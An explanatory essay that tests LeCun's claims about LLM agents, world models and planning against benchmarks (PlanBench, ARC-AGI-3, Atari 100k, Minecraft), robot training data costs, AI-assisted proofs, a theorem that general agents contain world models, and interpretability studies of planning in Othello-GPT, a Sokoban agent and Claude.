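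The dynamics change when the same action starts to have a different effect, as when snow covers the road or a software update alters what a command does. The world model is then wrong, and a planner will search through false predictions. But the planner can compare the predicted state with the observed one after every step and so learn what went wrong, while the reward used to train a policy measures only how well the attempt went.

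How a change is classified depends on what the agent can observe. A person would see the locked door in the corridor as a change of surroundings, but the robot's state didn't include the door, so for its world model the dynamics had changed.

### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

PlanBench is a set of planning puzzles. In its best-known puzzle, Blocksworld, the solver must rearrange stacks of blocks by picking up and putting down one block at a time. A disguised version keeps the same rules but replaces the words for the actions and relations with unrelated ones such as "attack" and "feast". Because only the names change, a conventional planning program solves both versions equally well. Valmeekam and colleagues, who created the benchmark, gave 50 people a puzzle with the ordinary names, and 39 found a valid plan.

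In 2024 the same group found that every ordinary LLM solved less than 5% of the disguised puzzles, though the best solved more than 60% of the plain ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 98% of the plain puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested newer models on a different, harder set of puzzles. GPT-5 roughly matched a strong conventional planner when the names were ordinary. Disguising the names still lowered every LLM's performance, but by less than in earlier studies.

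The early results fit LeCun's view that the models follow a learned recipe, since renaming the actions wouldn't affect a system that searched using the stated rules. The later results suggest that models depend on familiar words to varying degrees, and that training them to reason reduces this dependence even without a separate world model.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, makes nearly everything unfamiliar to the agent at once. The agent plays short games on a coloured grid without instructions. It has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. People with no training on the games could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored below 1% at launch.

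That score depends on how many actions an agent takes. An agent that finishes a level with ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets (1/10)², or 1%, for that level. A very low score can therefore result from slow, wasteful exploration as well as outright failure. Both would fit LeCun's argument, because a good learner of world models should be able to work out a game's rules from a few moves. But the launch scores are for models from March 2026 and don't show what current agents can do.

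Robots have done better in unfamiliar surroundings than the argument might suggest. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model called π0.5 on about 400 hours of recordings from roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. It then had a robot running the model tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside the training data. The robot made mistakes but could complete many of the tasks. Performance improved with more training homes, and with about 100 it nearly matched that of a version trained in the test homes. The model outputs the next subtask in words, such as picking up a plate, and then outputs movements, without comparing predicted outcomes. This suggests that varied training data can make up for not planning when only the surroundings change. The experiment didn't test new kinds of chores or new physics, and people would find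 all of the tasks easy.

LeCun told Manyika that an LLM can look stupid simply because it hasn't trained on a particular version of a question. Google researchers tested a similar claim in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026). Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 86%.

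That is a high score on questions chosen because they are hard for AI. The drop to 86% doesn't by itself show that the variants were harder than the original question, because random errors at a rate of 3% would also reduce the chance of five correct answers in a row to 86%. Random failures on easy questions are still a problem for an agent that has to take many steps. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than with text. This fits LeCun's view that AI copes worse with images than with words, but the exam doesn't test whether a model can predict the effects of its own actions.

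### Proofs of open problems

In mathematics, AI systems can now solve new problems the first time they see them by searching for a solution. LeCun had asked on a slide in April 2026 why AI systems can't do this. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list several results from 2026: the refutation in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, OpenAI's solution in September to the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and its answers in October to hundreds of other open questions. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It proves the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers from 1859.

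An open problem is new in a strong sense because nobody can have put its solution in the training data. The Riemann proof is also a counterexample to the argument from token errors. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of a permanent error, the chance of a correct proof would be (1 − 0.000001)^17,000,000, or about 4 in 100 million. The proof is correct because errors were not permanent. Lean rejects an invalid step, and the prover can try another.

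Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. Alpöge may have supplied the direction whenever Claude was stuck, which would make the result weaker evidence that Claude can handle new situations on its own. Hundreds of other solutions are harder to explain this way, although De Toffoli and Duede note that mathematicians also disputed how much of the Navier-Stokes proof was due to AI.

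The other objection is that the proof brings no understanding. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would fill 60,000 pages and that Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary. Understanding matters a great deal to mathematicians, but an agent can succeed at a new task even if its users learn nothing from the solution.

The proofs refute the second claim if it covers every kind of new situation. They are weaker evidence against the value of planning. Given the current state of a proof and a proposed step, Lean returns either the next state or an error. That makes it a world model by the definition used here, and its predictions are never wrong. An agent that works with Lean can try thousands of steps, see exactly what each would do, and discard the bad ones with almost no effort. LeCun could fairly call this search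 with an exact model of the consequences, supplied by the checker instead of learned by the network.

### How LeCun's reply narrows the claim

LeCun's reply is that coding and mathematics are exceptions. His April slides already contrasted AI's success at mathematical competitions with its inability to clear a dinner table, so he didn't invent the exception to explain away the autumn's proofs. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he repeated the contrast in Seoul in October, saying that AI can prove theorems while robots struggle with chores that a 10-year-old can do without training.

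LeCun told Manyika that an LLM can't predict exactly which word comes next, but it can give every word a probability because the vocabulary is finite. He said nobody knows how to do the same for all possible video frames, and most of the details in a frame are unpredictable anyway. In 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he says LLMs succeed in coding and mathematics because the sequences involved are predictable.

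Research on the theory of imitation learning gives this reply some independent support. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grow exponentially when actions are continuous and at most polynomially when they are discrete. But their result concerns the actions an agent outputs, while LeCun is mostly talking about the data the agent has to predict.

The reply narrows the claim on LeCun's slide, which covers LLM-based agents in general. If success in symbolic domains doesn't count against him, then his prediction that agents will fail in new situations applies to robots, cars and factories, but not to most of today's language-model agents, which work with symbols in the form of code, documents and web pages.

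Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can definitely be tested. On this view, the important distinction is whether an agent can check its work and undo its mistakes. It can do both with a proof, and with most code before its release. Sending an email or deleting a company's only copy of a database is just as symbolic, but the agent can't undo it. LeCun's warning about agents is most plausible for such irreversible actions. The mathematical results provide little evidence about them, because a failed proof attempt does no damage.

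## What learning without planning costs in data

LeCun's third claim, that agents without planning need enormous numbers of examples, matters most for machines that act in the physical world. A robot's attempts happen in real time and may break something, and each demonstration takes up someone's working time. In mathematics, a failed proof uses only computing time, so an AI system can learn from as many attempts as its developers can pay for.

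### Goals times situations

Suppose a household robot has 20 possible goals and can find itself in 50 situations, and nothing it learns about one case helps with another. A policy needs an action for every combination of goal and situation, which makes 20 × 50 = 1,000 entries and requires at least as many examples. A world model needs the next situation for every combination of situation and action, which makes 50 × 4 = 200 entries if the robot has 4 actions. The same 200 entries work for all 20 goals, because a new goal changes only the planner's objective. Adding a 21st goal takes 50 more examples for the policy and none for the world model.

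The saving shrinks as the number of actions grows. With 20 actions the world model needs 1,000 entries too, and a robot arm can move in practically endless ways. Networks also don't learn each case separately. A policy that takes the goal as an input can use what it learned about fetching cups when it has to fetch a plate, and a recording of a trip through the hallway to the kitchen also shows how to reach the hallway. Counting entries therefore shows why a world model could save data, but measuring how much it saves requires experiments.

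*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with planning in a JEPA world model, using recorded behaviour without reward labels. Policies trained by reinforcement learning did best when the recordings were plentiful and good. Planning did best when data were scarce, the layout was new, or a solution required joining parts of separate recordings. We would expect this from the count, since a planner cannot improve a policy that already has all 1,000 entries filled in.

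### The child's bytes

LeCun's arithmetic in comparing a four-year-old with an LLM is correct. The LLM's 3 × 10^13 tokens at 3 bytes each come to 0.9 × 10^14 bytes of text, and the child's optic nerves carry 1.15 × 10^14 bytes in 16,000 waking hours. But the child's total is only 1.3 times the LLM's, and it would be the smaller of the two if each nerve fibre carried 0.7 bytes per second instead of 1, so it is safer to conclude that the amounts are similar.

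Two datasets with the same number of bytes can differ in how much there is to learn from them. Most of what a child sees at any moment is the same as what they saw a moment before. If a program could compress the visual stream 100-fold and the text 4-fold (made-up but plausible figures), the text would contain 25 times as much information per byte. LeCun's defenders can correctly reply that a network learns to predict by finding these regularities, and that a stream without any would be noise. But this also means that raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

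A child blind from birth receives nothing useful through the optic nerves and still learns to talk, reason and get around, so a person can acquire common sense without 10^14 bytes of vision. This doesn't refute LeCun's view that experience of the physical world matters, because children also get that experience through touch, hearing and movement. Evolution contributes too. The human genome would fit into less than a gigabyte, which is far too little to store years of experience but enough to specify reflexes and ways of learning that an untrained network lacks. Some of a child's efficiency may therefore have nothing to do with planning.

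The comparison also assumes a model trained on text alone, but many current models train on images and video too. Vedder describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the first publicly released vision-language model whose pretraining included both first-person video of people and recordings of remote-controlled robots. He credits this data for the model's ability to control robots zero-shot on basic tasks.

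### Twenty hours at the wheel

Companies such as Waymo now carry paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. LeCun asks on his slides for a Level 5 car, the industry's term for one that can drive anywhere a person can. Robotaxis are Level 4, which means they drive themselves only in areas and conditions their operators have chosen. They show that machines can learn to drive well within those limits, but not how much data this takes. The miles they have driven in service help measure how safe the finished system is, but they aren't the amount of practice it needed.

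Robotaxis are also a poor test of the claim about agents without planning, because their software typically predicts where other road users will go and chooses among possible paths for the car. If robotaxis need a lot of data, that can't be explained simply by a failure to predict.

The teenager's 20 hours of driving lessons should also be compared with the data a machine needs for a new task after pretraining. At the four-year-old's rate of 4,000 waking hours a year, a 17-year-old has had at least 68,000 hours of experience, and the lessons add 0.03% to that. According to *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, an overview by the venture capital firm Wing, the company Rhoda AI pretrains a model on hundreds of millions of internet videos and then adapts it to a particular robot with as little as 10 to 20 hours of that robot's data. Adapting to a new arm is easier than learning to drive, and a company's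 best case is not a typical result. Still, the gap between people and machines looks much smaller when both counts leave out earlier general learning.

### Two hours of Atari

Games allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can give every agent the same amount of practice. In the Atari 100k benchmark, an agent gets 100,000 interactions with each of 26 video games, or about two hours of play. The professional tester who set the human scores had about two hours of practice too. For each game, researchers compute

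normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

so that 0 means no better than random and 1 means human level.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learns a world model of a game and searches through the model's predictions before each move. It was the first agent to beat human performance on both mean and median score after two hours of play. DQN, a well-known model-free agent, had needed 500 times more data to reach similar scores, so the evidence at that point favoured LeCun's argument.

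Two years later, *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) presented a model-free agent called BBF. It has a larger network than earlier agents of its kind, partly resets the network's weights at intervals so that it doesn't overfit to early experience, and makes eight learning updates for every interaction. BBF performed about as well as EfficientZero with much less computation. It used half of one graphics processor for 10 hours per game, while EfficientZero used four graphics processors and about 512 CPU cores for 8.5 hours.

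*EfficientZero V2* (2024) brings the main agents together with an improved version of EfficientZero:

| Agent | Searches before acting? | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | No, but practises inside its world model | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| EfficientZero | Yes | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| BBF | No | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | Yes | 2.43 | 1.29 |

A few games dominate the means. EfficientZero V2 scored nearly 14 times human level on Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and 0.1% of human level on Private Eye, a detective game. The medians are more informative, and both agents that search have higher medians than BBF. But BBF is well ahead of DreamerV3, which has a world model, so having one doesn't guarantee that an agent learns from less data.

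Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF roughly matched DQN's performance with one five-hundredth of the data, although neither agent plans. At least in these games, most of the enormous amount of data that LeCun attributes to learning without a world model was needed because of how researchers trained the agents at the time.

During training, however, BBF also learns to predict the latent representations of future states, and its performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed this objective. EfficientZero has a very similar objective. This suggests that learning to predict saves data even if the agent never uses the predictions to compare actions. Search helps further, especially when data are scarce, since EfficientZero V2's lead over other agents narrowed as they all got more practice.

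Work in 2026 hasn't settled whether agents learn more from the same amount of play with a world model or without one. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five copies of BBF together and averaged their estimates of how good each action was. With two updates per interaction, to save computation, the group scored 0.96 and a single BBF scored 0.84, where the score is the average of the middle half of all runs. The improvement took eight times the computation. Among world-model agents, *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a mean of 1.10 for a single agent that covers all 26 games, compared with 1.14 for the earlier STORM. Sharing one model halved the storage but didn't raise the score for the same amount of play.

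Feigenbaum and colleagues note that the benchmark leaves out games that require advanced exploration or memory. It also gives each agent only one goal per game, so it doesn't test reuse across goals, which the count of 20 goals and 50 situations illustrates.

### Recorded play in Minecraft

Minecraft is harder because a player has to gather wood, make tools, find iron and dig before reaching a diamond, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes how DreamerV3 learned to do this from scratch, without human recordings, within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at 20 steps a second. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* that an earlier model-free agent, VPT, used about 2,000 hours of labelled human play and then 230,000 hours of its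 own. They add that DreamerV3 had a simplified set of actions, so the difference can't all be due to the world model.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned a world model from 2,541 hours of recorded play, then practised by reinforcement learning inside the model's predictions. It never played the game itself during training. For comparison, the researchers trained a vision-language-action model, starting from Google's Gemma 3, to imitate the same recordings. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed before diamonds, in 29% of its 60-minute games, compared with 11% for the imitation-trained model. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of games.

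Dreamer 4's result is good evidence that world models save data, particularly since Gemma 3 had far more pretraining. One reason may be that the imitators learned only from stretches of play relevant to the task, while the world model could learn physics from all of it. The result is weaker evidence for planning, because the finished policy chooses its actions directly, without searching over alternatives. Also, even before any imagined practice, a policy trained to imitate the recordings did better when it started from the world model's network than when it started from Gemma 3.

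Ryu and colleagues have since built an agent with a different design, called Mirror. It generates a short video of how an expert would continue from the current moment, and a separate network infers which keys and mouse movements would produce that video. When trained on recordings with action labels, Mirror found diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4. Because Mirror generates only one desired future at a time, it is not a planner in LeCun's sense.

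Mirror can also learn without any action labels. It tries to follow its own generated video, observes what its actions did, and learns from the pairs of actions and results. After 5 hours of this practice, it beat every competitor that didn't use hand-written rules on a set of loosely defined tasks, such as building a beautiful waterfall. Those 5 hours correspond to the teenager's 20, but the video generator had already trained on 2,946 hours of other people's play and on demonstration videos of each task.

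### What robot demonstrations cost

Robots have no such supply of recorded play. According to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*, the largest openly available set of robot demonstrations, ABC-130K, contains 3,500 hours. That is less than a quarter of the time that the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake. By contrast, *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens of good-quality text, ten times what LeCun assumes for a typical LLM.

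Developers often collect demonstrations by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. A San Francisco startup offered people $20 an hour to walk its robot dogs through the city (Compton, 2026, *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs*). At that rate, 3,500 hours would cost $70,000, so wages are not the main obstacle. Every operator also needs a robot, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. Operators usually can't feel what the robot touches, which makes delicate tasks especially hard to record.

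Companies are therefore turning to video of people doing the work. The essay *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI* lists first-person video collections ranging from Apple's 829 hours to 100,000 hours from 14,228 industrial workers. Shao (2026) reports in *In the Race for Robot Training Data* that the startup Memories.ai pays gig workers to film physical tasks and has three leading AI laboratories as customers. The humanoid robot maker Figure has committed a billion dollars to collecting real-world data, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Here’s A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don’t Need A Billion Dollars*.

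This spending fits LeCun's claim that imitation is expensive. It doesn't show that planning would be cheaper, because video of people at work can be used to train a world model just as well as to train a policy, and some buyers may want it for that.

### Vedder's case for imitation and simulation

Vedder wants robots to learn by imitation and then by practice in a physics simulator. He expects them to become capable the same way language models did. He places robotics somewhere between imitating whatever data it can get and imitating carefully chosen examples, and describes it as "science rich and data poor". He agrees with LeCun that imitation alone won't produce reliable robots, and he thinks having people correct a robot's mistakes on every new task is unworkable. He would instead have the policy practise in simulated copies of real scenes before it goes back onto the robot.

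Simulated practice already works for walking. Figure simulated years of practice in a few hours, and the company Skild trained a four-legged robot for the equivalent of 1,000 years, after which it could walk even when engineers sawed its legs in half. Handling objects is harder. Understanding AI recounts a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to hammer a nail. When it was rewarded only for success, it learned nothing, because it never succeeded by chance. It took 50 hours of training when it was also rewarded for each partial step, and about 6 hours when it had 25 human demonstrations. This supports Vedder's order of imitation first, then reinforcement learning.

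Simulators get friction, soft materials and liquids wrong, and a policy that relies on those errors fails on a real robot. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to overcome this by varying the simulations. They generated 5,704 hours of robot movements in 94,200 simulated settings, and a policy trained on them could put a real apple on a real plate. They left cloth, rope, food and the fitting of parts for later. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed doubted that simulation would be enough. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) believes similar gaps between training and reality hold AI back in many office jobs.

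Building simulators may soon take less work. In *I changed my mind about world models*, Lorica (2026) describes an experiment in which a general-purpose AI model built a simulation from a physics engine and a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar. Coding agents then used the simulation to improve the robot's program. In one real trial the robot knocked the bar over, because nobody can reliably judge a bar's weight from a video. Lorica concludes that for well-defined industrial jobs, developers have to show what learned world models add.

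Vedder and LeCun disagree less than their slogans suggest, because a physics simulator is a world model that engineers wrote by hand. Vedder expects the simulator to be good enough for training, while LeCun wants robots to consult a learned model whenever they act. Vedder's approach looks better for rigid objects, because engineers know how to write down their physics. A learned model has the most to offer for cloth and food, if it can learn how they behave from an affordable amount of data.

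### The data a world model still needs

A learned world model needs video of how things behave, which can come without any record of actions, and some data that does record actions. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of Dreamer 4 on all 2,541 hours of video but gave them the matching keyboard and mouse actions for only part of it. With actions for 100 hours, the model gained 85% of the accuracy that the full set of actions would have added by one measure of image quality, and 100% by another. V-JEPA 2 used a similarly uneven mix of a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data.

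The model could also apply what it learned about actions to worlds it had seen only in video without action labels. When the researchers gave it actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, it still predicted their effects in two other worlds, with 76% to 80% of the benefit of full labels. When it had seen no video of the fiery Nether, its predictions there were poor. The model therefore still needs broad experience, but video without action labels can provide much of it.

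The other requirement is a variety of actions, including bad ones. In the household example, an expert pursuing one goal demonstrates one action in each situation and leaves the other 150 of the world model's 200 entries empty. A planner that considers one of the missing actions can only guess its result. A related problem is that a model trained mostly on success becomes too optimistic, so Hafner and colleagues trained the world model's predictions on a broad sample of play instead of the successful stretches. Random actions don't fill the gaps either. Ryu and colleagues point out that a robot moving at random will almost never grasp an object, so it won't learn what happens after a grasp.

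A world model replaces many demonstrations of particular tasks with a large amount of video and a smaller, more varied record of actions. This requires less data only if enough tasks use the same model. The household robot's policy needs 50 examples for each goal, while its world model needs 200 in total, so the two need the same number at four goals. Demonstrations may work better for a factory robot that packs one product, but a robot that has to do whatever a household asks has far more to gain from a world model.

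## Whether agents trained only to act contain a world model

A network trained to act through demonstrations and rewards may also learn how the world responds, since that could be the easiest way to get good at acting. It would then have an implicit world model, like the winter driver whose reflexes already allow for the ice. LeCun's first claim depends on the network learning little more than which actions to take.

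In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent can manage without an internal model because it can always look at the world instead. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that this idea has a limit, because an agent that is good enough at a wide range of long tasks must have an accurate world model encoded in its policy, no matter how its developers built or trained it.

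### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the world model is the table of all these probabilities. The agent can reach any state from any other and always observes its current state. Given a goal, its policy returns an action.

A goal can be a chain of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, or a choice between several chains. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

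The agent must also be competent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − d) times that of the best possible agent, where d is the failure rate. If the best possible agent achieves a goal half the time, an agent with d = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Suppose a robot has a 0.7 probability of picking up a wet glass each time it tries, and an examiner wants to work out this number from the robot's choices alone. The examiner gives the robot the goal of either pressing the left button and then succeeding in at most k of ten attempts, or pressing the right button and then succeeding in more than k. The robot's first press commits it to one option.

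If k is 2, the right button is the better choice, because the robot will probably succeed more than twice. If k is 9, the left button is better. The left button first becomes the better choice at k = 7, since the chance of at most six successes is 35% and of at most seven is 62%. The examiner raises k one step at a time, sees the robot change buttons at 7, and concludes that P is about 7/10, without needing to ask the robot for a probability or look inside it.

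The estimate is rougher if the robot is imperfect. With d = 0.1 it must still switch at 7, because pressing left at k = 6 would cut its chance of success from 65% to 35%, a much greater loss than d allows. With d = 0.5 it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. More attempts make the estimate finer, but each one adds two sub-goals (gripping the glass, then either holding it or not), so ten attempts and the button press make a goal of depth 21. The examiner can fill in the whole table by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and result.

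Richens and colleagues prove that the error of each estimate is at most

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−d)) )

For d = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the bound falls from about 0.24 at n = 11 to 0.07 at n = 101. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. This is true even of an agent that usually fails, since with d = 0.9 the bound still falls to 0.07 at n = 1,001.

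The guarantee is weak for rare results. If P = 0.01, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so a competent agent may treat the result as impossible. Lowering the bound to a tenth of P would take a depth of about 22,000. The failure rate also counts every failure equally, however much harm it does. An agent could meet the condition without having learned that a particular command occasionally wipes a database, which is the kind of mistake LeCun warns about.

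### Immediate goals

The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals, which must be met in the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind needn't have learned any of the probabilities, only which action gives the best chance of success. For example, a robot whose goal is to be holding the glass in the next second will choose a slow grip over a fast one whether their chances of success are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%, so you can't tell from its choice which pair is right.

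A policy that outputs one action at a time isn't necessarily limited to immediate goals. A coding agent outputs one command at a time, but reinforcement learning rewards it for the result of the whole attempt, which may come hundreds of commands later.

### Agents that act at random or can't see the state

The original proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and sees the full state of its environment. But language-model agents sample their actions and see only what their tools return. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

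If an agent randomises, the examiner can recover the probabilities only when its failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose its button would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would not depend on P. Even below that limit, the estimates are less accurate than for agents that don't randomise. For d = 0.1, P = 0.5 and n = 101, Cifuentes gives an error bound of about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

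The extension to hidden states is stranger, because it holds even for an agent that can see nothing. The goals have no deadline, so after the first button press the agent can move at random until it returns to the glass and grips it. Only the first choice takes skill, and to make it well the agent needs to know the odds. Cifuentes points out that an agent can achieve such a goal without knowing that it has, and that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for being slow. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the true probabilities.

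This makes the theorem less informative about everyday competence than it first appears. The test goals require an agent to judge odds correctly, but not to find its way around efficiently, as a useful robot must.

### Whether real agents are competent enough

Nobody trains household robots or coding agents on bets about how often an action will succeed. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also force an agent to learn a world model, but they leave identifying those tasks to future work. Until someone identifies them, good performance on ordinary tasks doesn't show that an agent meets the condition.

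Very long goals also pose a problem. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent cannot keep its failure rate below a fixed limit at every goal depth if it chooses its actions from the current state and the goal without randomising. Small weaknesses multiply when a goal repeats the same step. Suppose an agent is 10% less likely than the best possible agent to complete a particular step. If a goal requires that step 50 times, the agent's chance of success relative to the best agent's is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Its failure rate is then 99.5%, so the theorem guarantees very little about what the agent knows.

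Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. An agent that does well on these goals must have an accurate model of that transition, even if its model of other transitions is badly wrong. They note that a web task often depends on a single step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form. By this reasoning, a shopping agent could have an accurate model of checkouts and a poor one of refunds. A practical drawback of the audit is that the examiner must already know the transition's true probability, for example from a simulator.

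Both groups ran experiments in small artificial worlds. Richens and colleagues used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's guarantee worthless, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities fairly well. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and 0.034 for agents that had learned from 10,000. Lu and colleagues used a maze with 625 cells. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed their audit, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the audit, the agent often got stuck in loops.

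However, all these agents were planners with explicit world models. The experiments therefore show that an examiner can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but not that a neural network trained only to act has one.

Even a complete proof would not show how the agent uses the information. A table that listed the correct button for every possible goal would satisfy the theorem without ever comparing two predicted outcomes. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

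The theorem supports LeCun's argument less than the paper's title might suggest. Richens and colleagues take it as a reason to build explicit world models, because no agent can become general without learning one. But if training an agent to act well produces a world model anyway, a developer could also conclude that there is less need to build one separately.

### Board states in Othello-GPT

Researchers can also look inside a network to find out what it has learned. An influential early example was Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues presented in 2022. They trained it on about 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. The model received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to continue them with legal moves almost every time.

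The researchers then trained probes, which are small networks that infer a fact from a larger network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The best probes misjudged whether a square was black, white or empty about 1.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time on an untrained network. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. This showed that the network had learned on its own to represent the position and used that representation to choose its next move.

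A network can represent the current board without predicting the next one, a distinction Richens and colleagues make when they compare their result with probing studies. Othello-GPT is strong evidence that training on actions alone can teach a network about things it never observes, but weaker evidence that the network looks ahead.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The best evidence of looking ahead comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game through reinforcement learning over 250 million moves, with no built-in world model or search procedure. Its network keeps a memory laid out in the same 8×8 grid as the board and updates it three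 times before each move.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The simplest probes used only the numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square. They did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network must have worked out much of the agent's future route in advance.

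The researchers watched plans develop by reading the network's memory after successive updates. The network extended paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In one example, it began with an obvious route, but that route was blocked, so it switched to a longer one. The researchers could also steer the agent by changing the plan in its memory. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before a move.

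The evidence that the plans influence behaviour comes from interventions, so it is stronger than the evidence that the agent evaluates them, which comes mainly from examples. Still, the agent appears to foresee where its pushes will lead, although it is a System 1 agent by LeCun's definition. His claim that such agents can't do this is therefore too strong as a general rule.

It is much less clear how common such planning is. The Sokoban network's layout matches the board, its repeated updates give it time to search, and the game has simple, fixed rules. A robot policy that interprets camera images in a single pass through its network has none of these advantages.

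### Rhymes chosen in advance

Anthropic researchers found a form of planning in a language model in March 2025. They traced the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended with "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

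A model that outputs one word at a time can therefore choose an endpoint first and then find words that lead to it. This counts against the idea that generating text this way rules out looking ahead. But a poem consists entirely of the model's own actions, so the model doesn't have to predict how anything else will respond, whereas an agent changing a file has to anticipate what the rest of the program will do. The researchers also reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so they couldn't tell how often the model plans.

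### Taxi routes and detours

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a network can choose legal moves nearly all the time without understanding the world behind them. Its example is a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move unless that column is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, the program's move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

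Their better test starts with two routes to the same place. A network with a coherent map should accept the same onward directions after either route. They also tested whether the network distinguishes routes that end in different places.

They applied these tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns and usually found the shortest route. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' output contained impossible streets, including some that ran above others. The network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its trips without detours, about two-thirds when forced detours replaced 1% of its turns, and only 8% when they replaced 10%.

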